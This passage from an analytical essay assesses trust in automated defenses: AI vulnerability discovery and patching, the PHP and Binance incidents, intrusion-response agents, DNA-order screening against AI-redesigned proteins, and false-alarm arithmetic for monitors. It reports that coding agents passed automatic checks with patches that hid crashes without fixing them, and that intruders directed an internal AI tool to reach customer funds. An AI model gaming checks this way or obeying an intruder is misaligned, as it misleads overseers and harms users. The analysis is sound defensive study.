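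Published proofs of concept also need checking. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed more than 17,800 public demonstrations and write-ups of flaws in the first seven and a half months of 2026. Fake demonstrations written by AI had become common for well-known flaws, but VulnCheck usually rejected entries because they contained no working code.

### How many of the reported flaws get repaired

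Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes, which VulnCheck called "a staggering failure".

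The ledger makes the record look worse than it is. VulnCheck had traced 442 catalog entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which Anthropic updates only in occasional batches. The ledger also omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic was reporting 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087 reported flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). VulnCheck suspects that a bug in the ledger inflates the number of reported flaws, but if the newer figures are taken at face value, about seven out of eight flaws have no confirmed patch. Faghani's model predicted this backlog when discovery speeds up without a matching increase in repair.

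The ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. If so, the duplicates are some evidence that different searches find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders who act quickly, but slow defenders have to assume that attackers have found the same flaws.

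Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that AI has found. Only two of the 442 flaws whose discovery was traced to Anthropic have been used in real attacks, and *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar share for AI-discovered flaws in general. The share is probably low partly because most of these flaws became public only recently.

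### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

To check a patch automatically, a system rebuilds the program, runs the input that used to crash it, and runs the project's own tests. Zhang and colleagues measured how much these checks miss. They gave two general-purpose coding agents the proofs for the 63 planted flaws. Experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and judged 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent to be wrong. The better systems in the contest itself had a lower error rate, with 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong.

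Some of the bad patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for instance, an agent might limit the loop to a fixed number of repetitions. A patch to an image library prevented the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. Another patch made part of a program's encoding code unreachable.

The agents had met the specification set by the checks: the program must not crash on this input, and it must pass the existing tests. That specification is weak for the same reason that "at least as large as every score" was weak for the program that picks the highest threat score. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes than the 2025 models used in this experiment, but they would not make the tests stricter. The more accurate contest systems used stricter checks, trying each patch against several crashing inputs or attacking the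 patched program with random inputs for a few minutes before submitting the patch. A proof like those for the 123 libraries would go further, although a proof that a program never crashes would not show that its colors are right.

### Getting patches installed

Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft attributes the volume to language models. In November it fixed another 1,093, compared with an average of about 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Attackers were already using only one of the flaws fixed each month.

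Microsoft fixed over a thousand flaws in a month, nearly all of them before anyone is known to have used them, which is a large success for defenders. But the companies that run Microsoft's software have to install these fixes without breaking anything, and their security staff are under strain. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises them to set priorities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact, since severity scores alone are not enough. That is sensible when attackers use about one flaw in 70, but companies still have to guess which flaw attackers will use next.

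Operators of power grids, hospitals and factories find it harder to patch flaws, because much of their equipment is old or custom-built and they often cannot test a patch on it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the DARPA finalists found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Linux and Android, by March 2026. Yet Theori, which came third in the final, had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure operators. Some other operators did not see how the tools would work on their systems, and others could not get permission to use them.

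Researchers who find a software flaw usually give the software's maker a fixed time to repair it before they publish the details. In response to faster discovery of flaws, Anthropic cut this period from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and to 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A shorter deadline is right if attackers are likely to find the flaw within weeks. But a project with two volunteers and a long backlog might not have a patch ready before the details are published.

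### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 defenders nearly lost this race on a very large scale. PHP, a programming language that powers about 70 percent of websites, had for more than a decade contained two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so they went unrepaired. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, showed that the bugs could be exploited and told the PHP Foundation.

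The foundation released patches on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Either word had leaked or somebody had found the flaws independently. Many operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had installed. Arghire (2026) found in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that large-scale attacks began soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions. The two flaws prompted mass patching worldwide, according to Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026).

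By Whittaker's account, defenders largely averted a wave of mass break-ins. It's hard to say how much of this was due to fast patching and how much to luck, because nobody knows how capable the attackers were. The case shows that "cannot be exploited" is a judgment about attackers as well as about code. In the breach model, the chance of exploiting these flaws seemed close to zero in 2024, and two years of progress in AI raised it even though the PHP code hadn't changed.

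The world's websites depend so heavily on one program that a flaw in it exposed most of them at once, though a single patch could protect them all. SDI would have been similarly exposed if every battle group ran the same software, but there would have been no time to send out a patch.

### The Binance theft

Defenders' own AI tools can give attackers a way in. In late October 2026, thieves stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group. According to Binance's own account, summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the intruders deceived staff with a fake job interview, tampered with a developer tool, and used one of Binance's internal AI tools.

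Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that the intruders had been on engineers' computers for months and used the AI tool to reach the systems that control customers' funds. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the AI tool was a security tool or that its model was faulty. The tool had access that the intruders wanted, and they found a way to direct it. This is an old problem with permissions. A company that gives an AI agent wide access, perhaps so that it can respond quickly to attacks, also makes the agent a more valuable target.

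The unauthorized withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, averaging more than $26 million a minute. If the thieves took the money at a steady rate, an automatic halt after ten minutes would have kept the loss below $300 million. This is a strong argument for letting machines respond without waiting for people, but the machines don't have to be intelligent. A rule that pauses withdrawals above a set amount per hour is simple to specify, and engineers could prove that a program enforces it. The rule works without identifying the thief, though it fails if the thief can change the limit.

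### Detecting and answering intrusions

AI systems that look for intruders read logs of logins, network traffic and running programs, group related alerts, and decide which deserve attention. Some can also act, for example by disconnecting a computer or suspending an account. Their success is much harder to check than a patch. A week without alarms may mean that nobody broke in or that the system missed someone. Defenders often learn about a miss months later, and they may never learn about it at all. (False alarms raise a separate problem of arithmetic, which automated monitoring shares.)

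A wrong response can do as much damage as an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update meant to help its software recognize new threats. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. No AI agent made the decision, and no attacker was involved. The incident shows how much damage a shared mistake can do when defensive software has deep access to millions of computers and people cannot intervene in time.

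The main difference between AI that repairs software and AI that responds to intruders is that people can check a repair before relying on it. They can read a patch, test it, try it on a few machines and sometimes prove things about it, so they don't have to trust the model that wrote it. When an agent cuts off a server in the middle of an attack, nobody has checked the decision, so people have to trust the agent itself. Its owners can limit the damage by letting it take only actions that they can quickly undo, such as isolating a laptop, and requiring a person's approval for the rest. An attack designed to move faster than the approvals would make this arrangement harder to maintain, much as it would the human control that General Guetlein described for Golden Dome.

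### Cyber ranges and live exercises

Defenders test such agents on cyber ranges, isolated networks that imitate real ones, where attacks can do no harm. An early example was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which autonomous systems found, exploited and patched flaws on a controlled testbed. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of the later AI Cyber Challenge, describes the Grand Challenge's programs as simplified and its computer architecture as contrived. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software, but its contestants no longer attacked one another. Neither contest therefore tested a defense of real software against a live opponent. The contests mentioned earlier, in which AI agents attack one another's computers, have live opponents but use small practice systems.

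The CAGE challenges test responses to intruders more directly. Defense researchers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have run them since 2021, with programs that defend a simulated network step by step. In the early rounds, entrants knew which automated attackers they might face. Some of the leading entries learned a separate defense for each attacker, then identified the attacker from its opening moves. This strategy works well in the contest, but its success depends on assumptions that a real enemy can change, which is the weakness Parnas warned about.

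Exercises with human attackers are more realistic. The best known is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia has held almost every year since 2010. National teams defend the networks of an imaginary country, including its power supply and communications, while a team of experts attacks them over about two days. The attackers can adapt, and the defenders have to keep services running for simulated users. But the exercise mainly tests people, and they know when the attack will come. The crews in the Aegis tests of the 1980s had a similar advantage.

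Ranges can show whether an agent stops known kinds of attack, how fast it acts, and whether it breaks the services it is supposed to protect. An agent that fails these tests should not be used on a real network. Ranges give much weaker evidence about false alarms, because simulated users rarely behave as strangely as real ones, and real networks contain many forgotten machines and undocumented connections. The DARPA finalists faced a version of this problem after their contest, when they had to adapt their systems to a wider variety of inputs. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, built an entirely new system for medical devices.

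### Seven grounds for trust, three kinds of work

OTA's seven grounds for trust lead to different conclusions about repairing software, responding to everyday intrusions, and responding to a coordinated first strike on many organizations at once. The entries here are judgments, and people could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Ground for trust | Finding and patching flaws | Everyday intrusions | Coordinated first strike |
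|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive use and abuse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictable environment | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Cheap failures | Mostly | Sometimes | No |
| Stable requirements | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Well-understood predecessors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simple design | No | No | No |
| Disciplined development | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Cyberdefense tools are in constant use, as SDI would not have been. Attackers probe large companies every day, and when a tool fails, its makers can study the failure and release a fix. A missed flaw usually does no harm before somebody else finds it, and a bad patch can usually be withdrawn. This everyday work also has long-established predecessors, such as random testing of programs and antivirus software. On these grounds it looks more like the telephone network than like SDI.

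The main weakness of learned models is that they lack a simple design, since nobody can trace each requirement to a part of the model that meets it. This matters less for patching, because people can check the patch. For handling intrusions, it means that trust depends heavily on the model's record of use, and developers lose part of that record when they replace the model with a newer one.

### A first strike on many systems

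Suppose a hostile state spends years collecting unknown software flaws, then uses them all on one morning against banks, hospitals, power companies and the firms that supply their security software. Autonomous agents would have to respond within minutes. The Slammer worm spread that quickly without AI in January 2003, reaching about 90 percent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes.

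Most of Parnas's premises apply to this case. Defenders can't specify the attack in advance, because the enemy chooses it. They can't test the response realistically, because no test range reproduces thousands of real organizations and their dependencies on one another. They would also have little time to correct the agents during the attack. Unlike SDI's software, the agents would have years of daily use behind them, but in a different environment. The formula behind the even-odds rule gives an agent that has handled 10,000 ordinary intrusions without a serious failure about a 99 percent chance of handling the next 100. For a kind of attack the agent has never met, it has no relevant record, and the formula gives an even chance of handling the first one. That figure has little value as a forecast, because it reflects only the assessors' lack of information.

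Agents in different organizations may also fail together. The seven finalists in DARPA's contest designed their systems independently, yet about 94 percent of their spending on language models went to two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Defensive agents that rely on the same few models would probably share many of their mistakes. Agents protecting different organizations could also treat one another's emergency measures as attacks and cut off services that everyone needs, though nobody has good data on how likely this is.

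Cyberdefense differs from SDI in a few ways that favor the defenders. The attacker can practice on copies of individual products but can't rehearse against the whole set of targets either, so its planners would also be uncertain. The damage would rarely be as final as that of a nuclear explosion. A bank that loses its computers for a week can often rebuild them if it has kept copies of its data out of the intruders' reach.

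An organization can also test rebuilding. It can shut down a system on a quiet weekend, restore it from backups on clean machines, time the work, and fix whatever goes wrong. The test doesn't require guessing how an attacker will get in, and the organization can repeat it every few months. If an agent then fails to recognize a new attack, the organization loses days of work, but it has practiced recovering.

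## Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences

Deaths in a pandemic can't be undone the way lost data can be restored from backups, so defenders in biology try to keep dangerous material away from people who would misuse it. One place they can do this is the market for synthetic DNA. A researcher designs a gene on a computer and sends its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that builds the molecule and ships it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes synthesis as the bottleneck between digital design and physical reality, because a sequence can't infect anyone while it exists only as data.

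About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the guide. They and their research partners examined more than 200 other points where somebody could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A pipette seller learns almost nothing about the buyer's purpose, but a DNA company knows who the customer is and the exact sequence they want. Sentinel has a stake in this ranking, but the reasoning is sound. DNA companies also have an advantage over a missile shield, because customers have to come to them and get nothing until the company ships the order.

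### From order to shipment

A gene contains the instructions for making a protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and some are toxins. Screening software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software can compare both the DNA letters and the protein they encode, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), the search methods descend from BLAST, a program that biologists have used since 1990 to find related genes.

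If the match is close enough, the software flags the order and an employee reviews it. The company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A flagged order is often innocent. Vaccine laboratories, for example, need sequences from dangerous viruses, and the company may ask them for proof of approval before shipping.

Screening software flags a DNA order when its sequence matches a dangerous one closely enough, and someone has to set that threshold. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 100,000 harmless sequences a month. A high threshold flags 100 of them but misses 5 percent of dangerous sequences, while a lower one flags 2,000 but misses only 1 percent. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. If every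 flag led to one check, human review would cost about $1,400 a month at the high threshold and $28,000 at the lower one. With AI assistance, the lower threshold would cost about $2,400. Cheaper checks can therefore let a company afford a lower threshold and catch more dangerous sequences with the same software.

The company wants to know whether the DNA could do harm, and it uses similarity to known sequences as a proxy. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, which should clear an order only when it is very unlikely to pose a risk. In practice, the software clears an order if its best match is not a known sequence of concern. Most definitions of concern depend on which organism a sequence comes from, so the software may flag a customer who orders a harmless gene from a dangerous organism. It may also clear a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble any known sequence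 of concern.

### Deciding what belongs on the list

Screening tools do well on sequences that experts already agree how to classify. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the tools' developers a set of test sequences without the correct classifications. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97 percent of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements involved a single tool. They came from differences in search methods or in what the developers counted as a sequence of concern.

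Agreeing on that definition has taken much longer. According to IFP, industry and advisory bodies have spent nearly two decades asking governments to specify which sequences to regulate, and no government has done so in enough detail. A consortium of DNA companies, software developers and scientists has tried to write a definition itself. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* describes a collection of 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives, and common laboratory organisms. Four screening systems classified more than 80 percent of them the same way. Reviewers then wrote rules for the disputed cases. These rules so far cover viruses that could cause a pandemic, controlled toxins, and important classes of low-risk genes.

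A good list of known dangers is feasible, partly because only about 1,400 known microbes cause human disease and only a small fraction of those threaten public health on a large scale. But no list can include a harmful protein that nobody has yet made or studied, and proving that the software checks orders against its list correctly does not solve that problem. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) applied formal methods to how the system's computers exchange orders and results, but not to the choice of what goes on its list.

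### Proteins redesigned by AI

AI tools for designing proteins have made this gap more serious. A protein is a chain of building blocks that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The tools can propose a chain with quite different building blocks that should fold into nearly the same shape, which is useful for making medicines and industrial enzymes. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines whether screening software would still recognize dangerous proteins after such a redesign.

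The team, led by Microsoft researchers, worked entirely on computers. They generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, by heise online's count, and submitted them to four screening systems. The weakest system missed more than three quarters of them. The researchers then worked with the developers on an update, after which the systems caught 97 percent of the most dangerous variants, as GlobalSpec reported. These were the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The earlier figure was not limited to them, so comparing the two does not measure the improvement exactly. The 3 percent miss rate also does not mean that 3 percent of attackers would succeed, because attackers would not choose variants at random and would still have to make one that worked.

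The team did not make any of these proteins, so the study does not show that any variant would have been harmful. A direct test would have meant producing toxins. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins instead, and its results suggest that the design tools it tested may not be able to disguise a protein from the updated software while keeping it working. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) find this reassuring in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. IFP points out that the experiment covered only a few proteins.

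In the 2026 paper, Wittmann and colleagues also gave the updated systems a harder task. They cut the DNA sequences of 5,505 variants into about 700,000 pieces and added about 170,000 harmless pieces as controls. Two of the four systems did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, but alternative versions of both did better. The researchers conclude that updated software is effective against the design tools now in wide use, but warn that it would fail against tools able to design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones. Software that predicts function directly might help, but none is ready for use. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so their favorable conclusion about the updated software calls for some caution.

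Sentinel Bio, one of the main funders of screening, gave a more worried assessment four months later. Its new head of DNA security, Tessa Alexanian, is an author of both Wittmann papers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates. They expect the updates to work, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped.

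Researchers are trying other ways to prepare for unfamiliar sequences. *CRC-Screen* combines similarity with two other signals and tests its software on whole families of organisms held back from training. This is a tougher test than holding back random examples, though an AI-designed protein may not resemble any natural family. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has shown that it can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. The mark would probably do more to clear honest customers than to catch attackers, since nobody can make an attacker use a tool that adds it.

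### Test orders that companies shipped

Good software helps only if companies use it and act on the results. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes how a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in 2006. In a larger test in October 2023, MIT researchers ordered genetic material of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped it. The researchers placed the orders on behalf of an organization that does no laboratory work and asked for delivery to an office. Only one company detected a hazard and requested proof of biosafety approval, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024).

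Thirteen of the 38 companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members have agreed to screen. Twelve of these 13 shipped, as did 24 of the 25 non-members, so membership made almost no difference.

These results look very different from those of the NIST test, in which every tool caught more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern. They differ partly because the MIT researchers had lightly disguised their orders, as UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical center, reported. But the disguise did not hide the office address, so a careful check of the customer should have raised questions even if the software found nothing.

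The test's methods caused heated debate. IFP says several unpublished studies, done with industry and government, support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. IFP's authors took part in one of them. Outsiders can't check these results, although there is a good reason not to publish the names of companies that fail. In 2025, IFP's authors also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to a shared office without being asked any questions.

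The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research group, wants to make such tests routine. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to send realistic orders, with matching customer profiles, through companies' normal channels. This would test the staff and procedures along with the software. Testing this way is also cheap, since a typical gene costs $70 to $210, while one flight test of the American homeland missile defense system costs at least $200 million.

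### Who must screen in 2026

American companies began voluntarily screening DNA orders in the mid-2000s, after researchers built a poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Experts estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened (ARI, *Competitive Compliance*, 2026). Companies that screen pay for checks that their competitors can skip, and they have repeatedly asked governments to make screening compulsory.

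On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which covers DNA and its close chemical relative RNA. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, it replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened orders. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy from approved suppliers.

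NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy under which an approved supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the sequence, to a screener that NIST has verified. The supplier must also check its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

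The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded laboratories or the suppliers that serve only them. A future administration could revise it, and NIST's duties depend on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, relays reactions from several biosecurity specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not existing ones.

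Congress could extend screening to private customers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every company that sells to American customers and would require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for such a law. Congress had not passed one by mid-November.

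Britain has relied on guidance so far, though its government named mandatory screening a priority in 2025. IFP cites an estimate that every £1 spent on mandatory screening in Britain would save society £3.50. The estimate depends on an assumption about how many pandemics screening would prevent, and nobody has data on that. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes screening as a security measure, and New Zealand has also introduced a bill. IFP reported in June 2026 that governments had not yet put mandates into practice.

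ISO, the international standards body, already has a screening standard that companies can follow. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, wants American rules to match it. She expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad without a treaty. There is some evidence for this. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

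### When only some companies screen

IFP wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030. An obvious objection is that one careless supplier undoes the work of all the others. IFP answers with a model of an attacker who may try several times, and a simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose the attacker picks suppliers at random, a share c of them screen, and screening catches a dangerous order with probability e. A single attempt then succeeds with probability s = 1 − ce. Suppose also that each failed attempt has a probability r of ending the plot, because the police step in or the attacker gives up. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is

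s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

If e is 0.9 and r is 0.5, both invented values, the results are as follows.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Success on one attempt | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Incomplete screening can therefore help, and each further gain in coverage helps more than the one before. But the benefit depends on r, which is zero if nobody reports failed attempts and the attacker never gives up. In that case the attacker eventually succeeds in every row, so the duty to report flagged orders may matter as much as the duty to refuse them.

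The model also assumes that the attacker can't tell which suppliers screen. IFP wants to preserve this uncertainty and warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The new American policy will create a public list of approved suppliers, which fits poorly with that aim. Monrad and colleagues still welcomed the policy as a big step.

IFP compares partial screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. This comparison is too optimistic because someone planning a biological attack might need only one delivery, while a thief who keeps stealing cars will probably take one with a transmitter. If 2 percent of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one that does.

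### One barrier among several

An attacker who has the DNA still needs laboratory skill to turn it into a weapon. IFP describes a trial that measured how much AI helps with this, in which 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory work, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, though the group that had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. IFP expects later models to help more, which seems likely.

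If every barrier fails, the attacker has a large advantage. The genetic material for a poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002 and costs less than $1,000 today. An attacker may need to start only one outbreak, which then spreads by itself, while defenders have to protect billions of people. Even in the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

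Before the DNA ships, the defender largely has the advantage. Checking a customer costs a few dollars, while an attacker risks being reported to the police with every order from a company that reports suspicious customers. This justifies spending money on screening, but not relying on it alone. Gronvall points out that people can also modify pathogens without building them from scratch, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in natural pandemics.

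### The seven grounds and Parnas's premises

On OTA's seven grounds for trust, screening does much better with known sequences than with unfamiliar ones.

| Ground for trust | Known dangerous sequences | Unfamiliar dangerous sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive use and abuse | Use, but little abuse | No |
| Predictable environment | Mostly | No |
| Cheap failures | False alarms only | False alarms only |
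| Stable requirements | Mostly | No |
| Well-understood predecessors | Yes | No |
| Simple design | Mostly | No |
| Disciplined development | Varies | Varies |

Companies screen DNA orders every day, but IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. Defenders therefore have no known attack to learn from, whereas a company's cybersecurity staff may see attacks every week. A false alarm delays an experiment and may annoy a customer, but failing to catch a dangerous order could kill millions of people, and the supplier might never learn that it had shipped the material.

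Parnas's premise about specifications holds for proteins that nobody has studied, but it is much weaker for known pathogens and toxins, because experts can list them and debate each one.

His premise about testing is only partly true here. Researchers can run a million sequences through the software and send test orders to companies whose staff don't know they are being tested. SDI's engineers could do nothing comparable. But researchers can't responsibly find out whether thousands of redesigned toxins still work, so they don't know how many of the sequences the software misses are dangerous. Tests also cover only attacks that researchers thought of, which may not include the one an attacker chooses.

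DNA screening allows time for software repairs. A supplier can hold an order for days while someone telephones the customer's institution. Wittmann and colleagues helped developers repair their screening software before anyone is known to have exploited the weakness. Since approved American suppliers will have to keep records for eight years, they could also run old orders through updated software and report anything they had missed. Such a report might come too late to prevent harm, but it would give investigators the customer's name and address.

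The remaining premise is that people come to trust large programs by understanding the task and correcting mistakes. Companies can already do this for known sequences. If a supplier uses verified software, checks its customers and passes repeated tests with trial orders, there is good reason to believe it will usually stop a stranger from buying a listed toxin gene. There is no comparable reason to trust the software to catch a skilled attacker's new design. Against that attacker, the supplier depends more on customer checks, which can reveal a false identity or an implausible purpose even when nobody recognizes the protein.

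## Automated monitoring of networks, missile warnings and AI agents

DNA suppliers have time to investigate a suspicious order, but intrusion detectors, missile-warning systems and the software that monitors AI agents usually have much less. These three systems work in the same basic way. A detector scores each incoming event, such as a login attempt, a flash of infrared light or an agent's command, by how suspicious it looks. If the score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alarm, and a person or a program decides what to do.

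### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one event in a million is an attack, and that a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of harmless events. In a million events it will almost certainly flag the one attack, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless events. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of attacks detected and f the share of harmless events flagged, the chance that an alarm is real is

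b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When attacks are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on f. Perfect detection would barely change that share, but cutting f to one in a million would raise it to about half.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked through this problem for networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a site produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them belong to attacks. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches all 20 can flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records.

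An alarm that is probably false can still be useful. In the first example, an alarm raises the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, so defenders can examine about 1,000 events carefully instead of a million. Suppose a second, equally accurate detector checks those events. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, only about one false alarm will remain, and about half of the alarms left will be real. Together, the two detectors will still catch 98 percent of attacks. But if the second detector wrongly flags 10 percent of the first detector's false alarms, 100 false alarms will remain, and only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

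### Three false missile warnings

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. In a 1980 Senate report, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted about 150 American alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way. Three alarms, two American and one Soviet, became famous.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the President's emergency command plane took off, though the President was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no launches, and ended the alert within minutes. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site.

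On 3 June 1980, screens at several American command posts showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to show that the lines were working, and a faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers differed between command posts, which made no sense, and the sensors showed no missiles. The fault recurred three days later. The messages lacked a kind of error check that commercial networks already used.

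On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the warnings. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm before ground radars could confirm or rule out the launches. He later explained that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new system, though he admitted that he had not been sure.

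In the two American cases, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could get around it by checking the sensors directly. Petrov could not do this, and ground radar cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon. Waiting for that would have used up much of the half hour before impact, so he relied on his idea of what an attack would look like. His reasoning was sensible, but human judgment can also miss real attacks, and an enemy who knew how he reasoned could exploit it by opening a war with only five missiles.

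Three cases are weak evidence that people reliably catch such errors. By the formula behind the even-odds rule, three successes give an 80 percent chance of handling the next serious false alarm correctly, and only a 57 percent chance of handling the next three correctly. Assessors who know the warning procedures well could justify a higher figure. They also know that the satellites can detect launches, because countries regularly fire test missiles and space rockets, but nobody has had practice recognizing a real nuclear attack.

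### Conservative engineering

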